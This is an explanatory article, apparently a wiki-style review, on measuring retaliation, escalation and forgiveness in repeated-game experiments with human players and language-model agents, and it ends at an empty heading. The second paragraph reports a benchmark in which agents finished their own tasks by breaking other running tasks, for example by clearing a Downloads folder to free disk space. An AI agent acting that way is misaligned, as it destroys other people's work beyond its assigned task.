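# Measuring escalation, de-escalation and forgiveness in repeated-game experiments with AI agents

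## Repeated games in which agents can hurt each other

In a repeated game, the same players face the same kind of choice many times, and each knows what happened in earlier rounds. Economists and biologists use such games to study cooperation, because players who expect to meet again have reasons to treat each other well that passing strangers lack. Players can also hurt each other. If one takes an unfair advantage, or pays to reduce another's earnings, the injured player may use later rounds to hit back, hit back harder or let the matter drop. Measuring escalation, de-escalation and forgiveness means quantifying these responses. Most of the methods come from laboratory experiments in which students play for small sums of money. Since about 2023, researchers have also used large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, as players.

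The interest in AI agents is practical because these language models, which take actions on users' behalf, now interact with one another. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices sent agents built on the company's Claude models onto a trading floor, where they pitched books, haggled and struck deals with other people's agents. Agents can also come into conflict outside markets. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) attributes conflict to separate goals that clash over limited resources. In *ClashBench*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks that needed a resource already held by a running task. In 44.5% of runs, the agent finished its own task while the existing one failed. Their opening example is an agent that runs out of disk space while installing a package and clears the Downloads folder, forcing another agent to repeat a large download. The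 existing task in these tests was an ordinary program that couldn't respond, so the benchmark measures the initial interference but not any response to it. Those responses matter more as agents stay in place for longer. The framework in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes agents that become lasting entities with their own resources and reputation, and inequalities that compound over repeated interactions. Two agents that share a calendar or a server for months are playing a repeated game, and whoever runs them would want to know whether one act of interference is likely to lead to another.

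### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The best-known game of this kind has two players, who choose at the same moment whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Defecting means taking a private gain at the partner's expense. The usual payoffs are these:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 each | player 0, partner 5 |
| **Player defects** | player 5, partner 0 | 1 each |

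A round therefore has four possible outcomes: CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own move written first. Defecting earns a player more whatever the partner does, 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. But if both defect, they earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating. Taking turns exploiting each other is also worse than cooperating, since a player who alternates between 5 and 0 averages only 2.5. Ethan Akin's definition of the game in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) allows any four payoffs that keep the order 5 > 3 > 1 > 0, as long as two cooperators together earn more than a defector and a cooperator do, here 6 against 5.

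In a single round nobody can respond to anything. Over many rounds a player can answer a defection, and the prospect of an answer may prevent it. A strategy is a rule for choosing the next move from the history so far, and the simplest rules that react at all look back one round. Such a *memory-one strategy* consists of an opening move and four numbers, the chances of cooperating after each of the four outcomes. Four strategies come up constantly:

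| Strategy | Rule | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate first, then copy the partner's last move | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | As tit-for-tat, but let a defection pass one time in three | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Grim | Cooperate until anyone defects, then defect for good | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always-defect | Defect whatever happens | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

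Tit-for-tat won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980. Its weakness is a mistake. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one of them defects once by accident. In the next round the injured player copies the defection, while the offender copies the partner's earlier cooperation. One round later they have swapped roles, and as Akin shows, the alternation of CD and DC then goes on for ever. Generous players get out of the loop as soon as one defection goes unanswered. The rate of one in three comes from Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, whose 1992 simulation the philosopher Patrick Grim (1996), in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma*, reproduced: in a population of strategies that sometimes err, the generous variant ends up displacing tit-for-tat. (The strategy called grim has nothing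 to do with him.)

Experiments on language models have used almost the same game. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, played ten-round games with the payoffs above. They played some games against fixed policies, such as tit-for-tat and always-defect, and others against a second agent with a matching set-up.

The prisoner's dilemma is seriously limited for studying conflict because players cannot choose how much harm a defection does. Defecting lowers the partner's payoff by 3 if the partner cooperated (from 3 to 0) and by 4 if the partner defected (from 5 to 1). An injured player can therefore retaliate for longer but not more severely. Motives are also hard to infer, because defecting raises the defector's own payoff. A player who defects after a partner's defection may be punishing the partner, or may only want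 to avoid another payoff of 0.

### The public goods game with punishment

Economists deal with both problems by separating the choice to cooperate from the choice to harm. In the standard public goods game each member of a group of four receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a shared account. Every token in the account pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, whoever put it there. A player who contributes *c* tokens therefore earns

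20 − *c* + 0.4 × (the sum of all four contributions).

A member who contributes a token gets 0.4 back and so loses 0.6, but the group as a whole receives 1.6. Each member earns 32 if everyone contributes everything and 20 if nobody contributes. A free rider, who keeps all 20 tokens while the other three members contribute all of theirs, earns 44, and the contributors earn 24 each.

Experimenters add a punishment stage to the public goods game. In *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games* (Kamei and Tabero, 2025), students in York see what everyone contributed and may then send each other up to ten punishment points. Each point costs the sender 1 token and the target 3. Immediately afterwards, players who received points can punish the senders in return, at the same price.

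For example, one of the contributors, who has 24 tokens, sends 4 points to the free rider, who has 44. This leaves the contributor with 20 tokens and the free rider with 32. The free rider sends 4 points back, which leaves the contributor with 8 tokens and the free rider with 28. Each has lost 16 tokens, and nobody in the group has gained any.

Punishment points cost the sender tokens and earn none, so a player who cared only about money and knew which period was the last would never send one. This prediction is useful to experimenters because a punishment point sent in the final stage of the final period has no obvious selfish explanation, unlike a defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

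Nikiforakis (2004), in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, introduced the stage for hitting back by adding it to an earlier design by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter. He let only punished players act in it, because otherwise a player might hold back during the ordinary punishment stage and strike at the very end, when no reply was possible. Unlike Kamei and Tabero's points, each of his removed 10% of the target's earnings, so a single point would have taken 4.4 tokens from the free rider above and 2.4 from a contributor. This makes it awkward to compare the size of a punishment with the size of the response, whereas at a fixed rate of 1 to 3 a point does the same damage to everyone.

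A single retaliation stage allows only one reply, which is too few for a long quarrel. Engelmann and Nikiforakis (2012), in *In the long-run we are all dead*, removed this limit in one treatment by adding punishment stages until nobody punished or the players could no longer afford to. The players also kept the same identification numbers for all 30 periods, so grudges could carry over from one period to the next. Kamei and Tabero shuffled the labels every period to limit this.

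Language models have played a similar game, but without the retaliation that matters most for feuds. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) put agents in groups of seven and gave each agent 20 tokens. Agents that had opted into a sanctioning group could spend 1 token to deduct 3 from another member. The design had no stage for hitting back, and the agents' labels changed every round, so an agent that lost tokens could not single out its punisher later.

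### Provocation, retaliation and what can follow

A *provocation* is a harmful act by one agent to which another can respond, such as a defection or two punishment points. A *retaliation* is a later harmful act aimed at the agent who committed the provocation and caused by it, as when a player sends two points back because they received two. Causation is the hardest part to establish, because the order of moves in a log isn't enough to distinguish retaliation from points the player would have sent anyway.

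*Counter-punishment* is punishing a player for having punished someone. *Punishment, counterpunishment and sanction enforcement in a social dilemma experiment* (Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair, 2007) distinguishes avenging one's own losses from *sanction enforcement*, which is punishing a player for how they treated others, for example for letting a free rider off. The distinction matters in groups of four, where punishment points that look like revenge may have come from a bystander who had no losses to avenge.

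*Escalation* occurs when an agent retaliates with more harm than it suffered, for example when it loses two points and makes the other agent lose four. Retaliating with equal or less harm is not escalation, even if it prolongs the conflict by many rounds.

Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening (2012), in *Normative conflict and feuds*, define a *feud* as "a sequence of mutual retaliatory sanctions". Engelmann and Nikiforakis add that it lasts for an extended period. Neither definition includes a number, so anyone counting feuds has to choose one. A workable definition is an unbroken chain of retaliations between the same parties, of a stated minimum length. With a minimum of three, X and Y are in a feud if X sends points, Y retaliates, X retaliates in turn and Y retaliates again. If X had not responded to Y's first retaliation, there would have been only a provocation and a single retaliation.

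*Forgiveness* means that the injured agent cooperates, or withholds punishment, after a provocation. For example, it receives two points of harm and inflicts none in return. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, a review, uses the term more loosely and counts tit-for-tat as forgiving, presumably because it goes back to cooperating once the partner does. Under the narrower definition, tit-for-tat never forgives, since it answers every defection with a defection, while generous tit-for-tat forgives a third of them. The narrower definition is more useful for measurement because it distinguishes these two strategies, which the looser one groups together.

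*De-escalation* is a reduction in the harm an agent does, for example from four points to two. It is *unilateral* when the agent reduces its harm before the other side does. An agent that still does two points of harm has de-escalated but not forgiven. *Reconciliation* is the return of both agents to mutual cooperation for a stated number of rounds, such as three rounds of CC in a row after a run of defections. One agent's forgiveness may lead to reconciliation, or the other agent may keep defecting and collect 5 each time.

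### Why the cooperation rate is not enough

Experiments on language models often report little besides the cooperation rate, which is the share of all moves that are cooperative. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), for example, measures only the cooperation rate and the average payoff in its ten-round prisoner's dilemma, and these don't show whether a conflict ended.

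Two pairs of players can have the same cooperation rate over ten rounds even if only one pair ends its conflict. If both players in the first pair use tit-for-tat and one accidentally defects in the first round, they take turns defecting until the game ends, and their cooperation rate is 50%. In the second pair, both players defect for five rounds and then cooperate for five. Their cooperation rate is also 50%, but their conflict ends halfway through the game.

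The average payoff is a worse measure because it ranks the tit-for-tat pair above the reconciled pair. Each tit-for-tat player collects 5 five times and 0 five times, for a total of 25. Each member of the reconciled pair collects 5 from the bad rounds and 15 from the good ones, for a total of 20. If both patterns continued, the reconciled pair would not catch up until round 20. By then its cooperation rate would be 75%, so the cooperation rate would distinguish the pairs in a longer game. But most experiments on language models are not that long, and even in a long one the rate combines how often conflicts start with how long they last.

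Contribution levels can also hide feuds among people. Engelmann and Nikiforakis found that contributions were similar when players could punish once per period (13.5 tokens out of 20) and when they had no fixed limit (12.6). Punishment faded over time with the limit but stayed fairly high without it, which they attributed mostly to two feuding groups out of ten. This evidence is limited because so few groups feuded and the difference in total punishment was not statistically significant.

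### An exchange between two agents

Suppose agents A and B take turns sending each other punishment points. Each point takes the usual 1 token from the sender and 3 from the target, and both agents have enough tokens to continue. After A's opening move, each agent sends points in response to those it has just received.

| Move | Sender | Points | Cost to sender | Loss to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
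| 1 | A | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | B | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | A | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 | B | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 5 | A | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 6 | B | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A starts the exchange by sending 2 unprovoked points. B escalates to 4, A matches that, and B escalates again to 6, the most either agent sends. A then drops from 4 points to 3, which is a unilateral de-escalation because B had only escalated until then. B drops to 1. A forgives that point by sending nothing, and B, with nothing to retaliate against, sends nothing either. The exchange contains five retaliations after the first provocation, so it counts as a feud under any minimum length up to five. It destroys 80 tokens, 42 of A's and 38 of B's.

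Five quantities describe what the agents did:

- *Responsiveness*: how much an agent's retaliation changes when the punishment it received changes by one unit.
- *Retaliation ratio*: how large a retaliation is compared with the provocation it answers.
- *Termination probability*: how likely a feud that has reached a given step is to stop at the next one.
- *Time to reconciliation*: how many rounds pass before both agents are back to lasting cooperation.
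- *Rate of unilateral de-escalation*: how often an agent reduces its harm before the other side has done so.

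## What a record of free play cannot show, and the designs that can

In free play, two agents respond to each other and the experimenter only logs what they do. The log usually fits several explanations. If A and B both send 2 points in every round, A may be copying B, B may be copying A, or each may send 2 points whatever the other does. To tell these apart, the experimenter would need to see how A responds to a different number of points, and the log contains no such round.

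### Why a log does not reveal a disposition

Each agent's response becomes the other's next provocation. Suppose A sends 1 point in each of three rounds and 5 points in each of the next three, following a timetable of its own, while B always copies what it has just received. A's moves are 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, and so are B's. An analyst who wanted A's responsiveness would pair each of A's later moves with the points B had just sent. With the points received written first, the pairs are (1, 1), (1, 1), (1, 5), (5, 5) and (5, 5). The slope of the best-fitting line is the sum of the products of the deviations from the two averages, divided by the sum of the squared deviations in points received:

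12.8 / 19.2 = 0.67.

A never responds to B, but it seems to answer each extra point from B with two thirds of a point because B copies A, which accounts for the entire slope.

Agents also encounter only the histories that their own play produces. Two grim players who never make mistakes cooperate in every round, and so do two players who would forgive anything, so the two pairs produce identical logs. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) had five models play one another in games of "at least 10 rounds". Every model cooperated throughout, but they gave clearly different answers when the researchers asked what they would do after a defection.

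Fixed differences between pairs can also look like retaliation. Suppose both members of one pair always send 1 point, and both members of another pair always send 5. If an analyst pools the two logs, every observation is either (1, 1) or (5, 5). Points received and points sent then correlate perfectly, and the slope is (5 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 1, the same slope that two pairs of strict retaliators would produce, even though no agent is responding to its partner. The usual remedy is to subtract each pair's own average first. Every observation then becomes (0, 0) and no slope can be calculated, which is correct because these logs contain no information about responses. Subtracting averages doesn't solve the problem of the agent with a timetable, because that misleading pattern arises within a single pair.

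A known last round can change behaviour without any provocation. When Pal and colleagues announced that the game would last exactly ten rounds, GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game and in none of the earlier ones. The other four models cooperated to the end. If a partner had happened to defect in round 9, GPT-5's defection in round 10 would have looked like retaliation. Experimenters can avoid a known last round by ending the game at random. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, analysed games that had a 75% chance of continuing after each round. This probability still affects behaviour, because players who are unlikely to meet again have less reason to cooperate. Two studies are therefore comparable only if their continuation probabilities are similar.

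### A correlation between punishment received and punishment sent

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, looked for retaliation in Qwen 2.5, a family of models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Groups of four agents played ten rounds of the public goods game. After each round they could send one another up to 10 punishment points at the usual price. Teo then correlated the punishment an agent received in one round with the punishment it sent in the next:

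| Model size (billions of parameters) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 7 | 14 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.03 | −0.13 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

Even the strongest of these correlations accounts for less than 2% of the variation in punishment sent (0.13² = 0.017). The set-up is too weak to support Teo's suggestion, based on this result, that the models do not work out any retaliation between rounds.

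Agents learned from the prompt that the members they punished would not know who had done it. An agent that lost tokens therefore did not know whom to retaliate against, and the correlation could at best detect retaliation against the group or a guessed culprit. A more basic problem is that the punishment prompt printed in the appendix lists everyone's contributions in the current round but no points received earlier. An agent given only this prompt would not know that anyone had punished it, so even a very vengeful agent would have a correlation near 0.

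The software also recorded a punishment of zero whenever it could not extract a number from a model's answer. Teo expects this to matter little for a correlation, but false zeros pull a correlation towards 0 if they fall at random and push it up if they cluster in certain groups, as the pairs that always sent 1 or 5 did.

The appendix contains a better test of retaliation, which uses the first round. In three of the six model sizes, high contributors received more punishment than low contributors. Among people, this pattern can be revenge by free riders against those who punished them, but revenge is impossible in round 1 because nobody has been punished yet. In the 1.5B and 14B models, the pattern was already present in round 1, with slopes of 1.41 and 1.04 between a member's contribution and the punishment that member received, so revenge cannot have started it. In the 7B model, the slope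 was −0.54 in round 1 but 0.54 over all rounds. The pattern appeared only after round 1, so the first-round test cannot rule out revenge in that model.

### Cooperation frequencies from full-history play

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, used free play to describe how models respond to each outcome of the prisoner's dilemma. They entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in tournaments, mostly against standard strategies such as tit-for-tat. Before each move, a model saw up to 20 moves of the match's history. For each of the four outcomes, Payne and Alloui-Cros then calculated the fraction of times a model cooperated on its next move. The four fractions for each model have the same form as a memory-one strategy.

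Pal and colleagues object that these numbers are not strategies. The models could see many rounds of history, so their moves may have depended on much more than the last outcome. For example, a player that forgives a partner's first defection and defects for good after the second can have different forgiveness rates with different partners, even though its rule stays the same. If the partner defects once, the player cooperates after its only CD round, a forgiveness rate of 100%. If the partner cooperates again and then defects a second time, the player cooperates after one of two CD rounds, a rate of 50%.

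The published frequencies vary with the opponents. In tournaments where each match had a 10% chance of ending after every round, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated after 15.5% of the rounds in which its partner had exploited it. This rose to 23.4% when the experimenters kept reintroducing a player that moved at random. It was 47.3% in a tournament whose other entrants were two more language models, a random player and a program that infers its opponent's strategy. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe the increase to 23.4% as the model becoming more forgiving. The model may have become more forgiving, or the new opponents may have led it into different histories of play, and the frequencies are consistent with either explanation.

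Some frequencies can't be calculated because the model never had to choose a move in the relevant situation. When matches had a 75% chance of ending after each round, GPT-4o mini never defected first, and every match in which it retaliated ended immediately, so there is no figure for what it does after exploiting a partner or after mutual defection. The 16.7% rate of cooperation after a partner's defection appears to be based on only six cases, since the model retaliated five times. The frequencies still describe these tournaments, but they are a poor guide to how a model would treat a new opponent.

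### Scripted partners

An experimenter can break the feedback between two agents by fixing one side's moves in advance. In the prisoner's dilemma, the script might have the partner cooperate for three rounds, defect in round 4 and cooperate from then on. In the control script, the partner cooperates in every round. The experimenter runs the agent many times, picks one of the two scripts at random each time, and compares the agent's moves from round 5 onwards. If the agent defects in round 5 in 70% of the games with a provocation and in 10% of the games without one, the provocation raised its defection rate in that round by 60 percentage points. In a game with punishment points, scripts that send 0, 2, 4 or 6 points would show how the response depends on the size of the provocation.

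The comparison shows the effect of the provocation because provocations are assigned at random and the script can't react to the agent. It assumes that the agent takes the partner for an ordinary player. A scripted partner never de-escalates in response to a concession or escalates in response to retaliation, so the design can't establish how long a feud between two real agents would last. In a long game the agent may also notice that its moves don't affect the partner's, and exploiting the partner then becomes the sensible policy.

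Studies of language models often fix the partner's rule rather than its moves. Pal and colleagues' review of earlier work describes an experiment in which Phelps and Russell paired GPT-3.5 with always-cooperate, always-defect and two versions of tit-for-tat. The first two partners' moves are fixed in advance, but tit-for-tat responds to the model's moves, so the model's own conduct again determines which histories it meets. The review also covers a study by Fontana and colleagues, who used a partner that cooperated at random with a set probability for 100 rounds. This partner's defections did not depend on the model's moves, and the experimenters could change how often it defected without altering the rest of the game.

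Experimental economists also cannot tell human participants that another player made a move when nobody did, because their field does not accept deception, as Brandts and Charness (2011) note in *The strategy versus the direct-response method*.

#### An injected betrayal

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, inserted scripted moves into a game that had been free until then. Two agents built on Google's Gemini Pro each chose a quantity to produce. An agent that produced *x* while its partner produced *y* earned

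*x* × (15 − *x* − *y*),

so producing more hurts the partner. Two selfish players would settle on 5 each and earn 25, whereas at 3.75 each they earn 28.1. The agents had reached 3.75 by round 5. In round 6 the experimenters set the partner's quantity to 5.625, which is the most profitable choice against someone who stays at 3.75. The agent's answer was 5.0. In round 7 they lowered the partner's quantity to 2.5, as a kind of apology, and the agent went back to 3.75.

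Yao and colleagues call the first response retaliation and the second forgiveness. We can use the payoffs to check how much of this is self-interest. An agent that expects its partner to produce *y* earns most by producing (15 − *y*) / 2, which is 4.69 when *y* is 5.625. Three quarters of the agent's increase, from 3.75 to 5.0, is therefore what a purely selfish player would have done. The remaining 0.31 lowered the agent's payoff by about 0.1 and the partner's by about 1.8, so it could be punishment. But 5.0 is also the quantity on which two selfish players settle, so the agent may simply have given up on cooperation. The recovery is better evidence of forgiveness, because the agent earned 32.8 when the selfish answer to its partner's 2.5, which is 6.25, would have earned it 39.1.

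Yao and colleagues also convert the agent's choices into two weights, one for concern about the partner's earnings and one for keeping the two quantities equal. A single choice can't determine both. They set the weight on the partner's earnings to 0 and get a weight of 1 on equality, which they interpret as punishment. If they had set the first weight to 0.1, the same choice would imply a weight of 1.9 on equality.

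They show one such game, and no control game in which the partner stayed at 3.75 in round 6. Their instructions may also have influenced the agent's response. In a sample prompt for a companion game about bidding for resources, they advise the agent to punish a partner that exploits it. If the prompt for the quantity game contained similar advice, the agent was at least partly following instructions. Running the game several times with a control, and without any advice on punishment, would settle most of these doubts with little extra effort.

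### Controlled histories

An experimenter who controls the history doesn't need a partner for the agent. The experimenter describes a past outcome, asks for the agent's next move, and repeats this for each outcome of interest. Economists call this the *strategy method*. Pal and colleagues explained the prisoner's dilemma to each model using the neutral letters L and R for the moves, stated what both sides had chosen in the previous round, and asked for a choice. They did this 50 times for each of the four outcomes, and also asked for an opening move 50 times. The 250 answers give the five numbers that define a memory-one strategy, which they could use to calculate how the model would fare against opponents it had never played.

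The strategy method is especially useful for events that rarely happen. Brandts and Charness describe a game in which the first player could either end the game or let the second player decide. Only five of 66 first players let the second player decide, so an ordinary experiment would have collected five decisions from second players, while the strategy method collected 66. Long feuds are also rare, at least between agents that mostly cooperate.

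The main difficulty with asking players for a complete strategy is the number of possible histories. One round of the prisoner's dilemma has 4 outcomes, two rounds have 16, and ten rounds have over a million. In a four-person public goods game with 20 tokens each, the other three members can contribute in 9,261 different combinations. A player who had to state a punishment for each member in every combination would make 27,783 decisions. Experimenters therefore limit either the histories players must respond to or the answers they can give. In the experiment that Gill and Rosokha analysed, 394 students chose from a menu of ten strategies at the start of each game. The menu included the eight that earlier research had found most common.

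Some models respond to more than the last round, so describing only one round to them can miss part of their strategy. When Pal and colleagues described two past rounds instead of one, Claude Sonnet 4 still defected after a round of mutual cooperation if its partner had exploited it in the round before. No memory-one strategy can represent this. Their method is therefore open to an objection similar to the one they raise against cooperation frequencies, because a model that sees its whole history in actual play may behave differently than when it sees a single round.

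### Stated histories and lived ones

Researchers have long disputed whether people respond to stated histories as they do to real ones. Brandts and Charness surveyed 29 comparisons between the strategy method and ordinary play. Sixteen showed no difference, four showed a difference, and nine had mixed results. The evidence for the repeated prisoner's dilemma is fairly reassuring, since Gill and Rosokha cite two studies in which the strategies people stated resembled those researchers estimated from round-by-round play.

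The strategy method and ordinary play differ most on punishment, which matters most here. In one of the surveyed experiments, 42% of players paid for a cheap punishment after a partner had actually treated them selfishly, compared with none of the players who had to decide in advance. In a prisoner's dilemma with sanctions, similar shares of cooperators punished under both methods, but their sanctions against defectors were nearly twice as heavy in ordinary play. On this evidence, the strategy method underestimates how severely people retaliate. It seems safer for comparing conditions, because Brandts and Charness found no treatment effect that appeared under the strategy method but not in ordinary play.

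Errors in measuring forgiveness can go either way. In another surveyed experiment, participants both submitted a strategy and made an actual choice. When the experimenters recommended a grim strategy, 8 of 30 choices departed from the submitted plan, typically because someone cooperated where the plan required defection and so was more forgiving than they had planned to be. *Strategy vs. direct-response method* (2026), an online experiment with over 8,000 participants, found that the strategy method did not change how often people rewarded cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first. It did make them cooperate less often after a defection, which the study interprets as fewer mistakes. A forgiveness rate counts cooperation after a defection, so if this interpretation is right, some of the forgiveness observed in ordinary play is inattention.

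A further, theoretical objection comes from Chen and Schonger (2023), who argue in *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method II* that the strategy method may be severely biased because its equivalence to ordinary play holds for monetary payoffs. A player who also cares about something else, such as the satisfaction of revenge, may choose differently under the two methods.

With language models the problem is different, because a model's past often reaches it only as text. In the ten-round games that Pal and colleagues ran, every prompt listed all the earlier rounds. If someone wrote the same prompt about rounds that had never taken place, the model would receive an identical input and would answer with the same probabilities. Stated and lived histories come apart when the text differs. A stated history may be shorter, or the agent may keep its own earlier reasoning in view, as is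 possible when an experimenter runs a whole game in one continuing session. Formats vary as well. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior in Dynamic Routing* (2025) reports that studies of repeated games present the past in anything from tables to chat-style exchanges, which makes their results hard to compare. (How far wording alone can change an agent's behaviour is a separate question, taken up later.)

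Teo's experiment on Qwen models appears to contain this kind of mismatch. Teo asked the models what they would contribute if the other three members each contributed a stated amount. The 32B model gave between 0.47 and 0.70 tokens more for each extra token from the others, depending on how much randomness the settings allowed. This is close to the 0.5 to 0.7 range for people who cooperate conditionally. But in free play, the models' contributions stayed flat or rose slightly from round to round, while people's fell by 0.91 tokens per round. Teo concludes that the models do not revise their behaviour during a game.

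Identical conditional cooperators can also produce a flat record. Suppose each of four agents contributes 4 tokens plus 0.6 times the others' average contribution in the previous round. If all four start at 10, each contributes 4 + 0.6 × 10 = 10 in the next round, and in every round after that. The agents respond strongly to one another, but the record doesn't show it because no contribution ever changes. Replacing three of them with scripted partners that suddenly contribute nothing would reveal the response, because the remaining agent would drop to 4 in the next round.

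Researchers could test directly whether a model responds to a history it is shown as it does to one it has played through. They would take histories from finished games, present them to fresh copies of the same model in the strategy-method format, and compare the answers with the moves that followed in the original games.

### Random errors

An experimenter can also let both agents play and occasionally change a move, instead of replacing one of the agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, the computer might reverse each chosen move with a probability of 5%. Both agents see the altered move, and the log records the intended move as well. Because the changes are random, the defections they produce are not due to a grudge, a schedule or the pair's history.

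The analyst then selects the rounds in which both agents had chosen to cooperate, and compares those in which the computer reversed the partner's move with those in which it changed neither move. Suppose there are 50 rounds with a reversal and 950 without. If the agent defects next after 30 of the 50 (60%) and 19 of the 950 (2%), the reversals caused the difference of 58 percentage points. The computer can also reverse the agent's own move, which tests whether the agent puts up with retaliation for an accidental defection. In a game with punishment points, the computer would add or remove points at random.

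The result depends on whether the agents know that errors can happen. Pal and colleagues report that in earlier research, GPT-4 refused to cooperate again after a single defection, but would do so once the experimenters mentioned that the other player could make mistakes. An agent that knows about the errors is deciding how to treat a possible accident, while one that doesn't know takes every defection to be deliberate, so experimenters need to choose which response they want to measure.

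Random errors preserve the full exchange between two live agents, so they can also show how long a pair takes to recover. But this design requires many games. At an error rate of 5%, a partner makes an average of half an error in a ten-round game, so collecting 50 errors takes about 100 games. Raising the rate yields more errors but changes the game, because defections become less informative about the other player's intentions. Only the first response can be attributed to the error alone. Later moves also depend on how the two agents have since reacted to each other, although the error still caused the episode as a whole.

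### Punishment stages that continue until nobody punishes

Scripts, stated histories and errors are good at isolating a single response, but a feud is a series of responses. Engelmann and Nikiforakis ran an open-ended treatment that can record the whole series. After each punishment stage, the players see who punished whom, and another stage follows as long as anyone sends points and can afford to. Fixed identification numbers let players direct each reply at the intended player.

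The log therefore contains complete feuds, with the size of every retaliation and the point at which each player stopped. The design assumes that players have enough tokens to continue. In the earlier exchange between A and B, B would have run out of tokens if both had started with 20. A's first 2 points would have left B with 14, sending 4 points back would have left it with 10, and A's next 4 points would have taken 12. The feud would have ended after three moves, before B could escalate to 6 points. An analyst must therefore treat such a feud as interrupted rather than ended by a player's choice. The same applies to feuds cut off by a stage limit, which experiments with language models would probably need.

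Open-ended stages are still a form of free play, so the problems of feedback and fixed differences between pairs remain. Players who expect a long quarrel may also avoid starting one, and the feuds in the log then come from the minority who took the risk. An experimenter could solve part of this by combining designs. The computer would send the first punishment points at random, in one player's name, and the stages would then continue until nobody punished. This would randomize who received a provocation and still let the players decide how the feud ended.

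### Which design suits which quantity

Under any design, experimenters can measure responsiveness, the retaliation ratio and unilateral de-escalation only in a game that lets agents choose how much harm to do.

| Quantity | Scripted partner | Controlled history | Random errors | Open-ended punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Yes, if the scripts vary the harm | Yes, for the histories stated | Yes, if the computer varies the harm | No, because feedback remains |
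| Retaliation ratio | Yes, with a control script | Yes, with a harmless history for comparison | Yes, if the computer varies the harm | Only the relative size of successive moves, whatever caused them |
| Termination probability | Only how soon the agent itself stops | Only the agent's chance of stopping at each stated step | Yes, if the game is long enough | Yes, unless tokens or stages run out |
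| Time to reconciliation | Only the agent's own return to cooperation | Only by simulating play between two stated strategies | Yes, counted from the error | Only if more rounds of contributions follow |
| Rate of unilateral de-escalation | Yes, while the script holds the partner's harm steady | Yes, for the histories stated | Yes, but from few cases | Yes, as a description of what happened |

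## How strongly retaliation responds to punishment received

An agent's *responsiveness* is the slope *b* in the line

points sent = *a* + *b* × points just received from the same agent.

The intercept *a* is what the agent sends when the other agent has just sent it nothing. An agent with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1 repays every point with one point and otherwise leaves its partner alone. An experimenter who tries only one size of provocation can't find either number, because very different agents may give the same reply to it:

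| Intercept *a* | Slope *b* | Sent after 0 points | Sent after 2 points | Sent after 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A positive intercept means that the agent punishes partners who have not just punished it. Something else may have provoked this punishment. In a public goods game, free riding provokes punishment, which raises the intercept unless the analyst accounts for contributions separately. Some of the rest may be pre-emptive retaliation. Nicklisch and Wolff (2011) let players punish over many stages and found that nobody punished players more cooperative than themselves in the first stage. They concluded that such punishment, common in single-stage experiments, mostly comes from people who expect to be attacked and strike first. The economist Stephen Cheung suggests the same motive, based on an experiment that used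 the strategy method.

### The slopes in the exchange between A and B

In the eight-move exchange described earlier, B received 2, 4, 3 and 0 points and replied with 4, 6, 1 and 0. B's slope is the sum of the products of the deviations from the two averages (10.25) divided by the sum of the squared deviations in points received (8.75), which gives 1.17, and its intercept is 0.11. A received 4, 6 and 1 points and replied with 4, 3 and 0, which gives a slope of 8.33 / 12.67 = 0.66 and an intercept of −0.08.

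This calculation leaves out A's opening 2 points because they were not a reply to anything. If the analyst counts them as what A sends after receiving 0, A's slope falls to 0.41 and its intercept rises to 1.13, so A appears to attack unprovoked as well, rather than only retaliate.

The slopes rest on four replies from B and three from A. Leaving out any one of B's replies moves its slope to somewhere between 0.57 and 1.5, and A's slope can land anywhere from −0.5 to 1.33. The standard error of a slope is roughly

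*s* / (*d* × √*n*),

where *n* is the number of replies, *s* is how far replies typically scatter around the line, and *d* is the standard deviation of the points received. If a script sends 0, 2, 4 and 6 points equally often, *d* is 2.24. With a scatter of 2 points and 100 replies, the standard error is 0.09, so an estimate of 1 would be compatible with true values from about 0.82 to 1.18. More data would not rescue the slopes of A and B, however, because they come from free play, where each agent's replies also shape what it receives.

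### Whether an agent retaliates, and how much it sends

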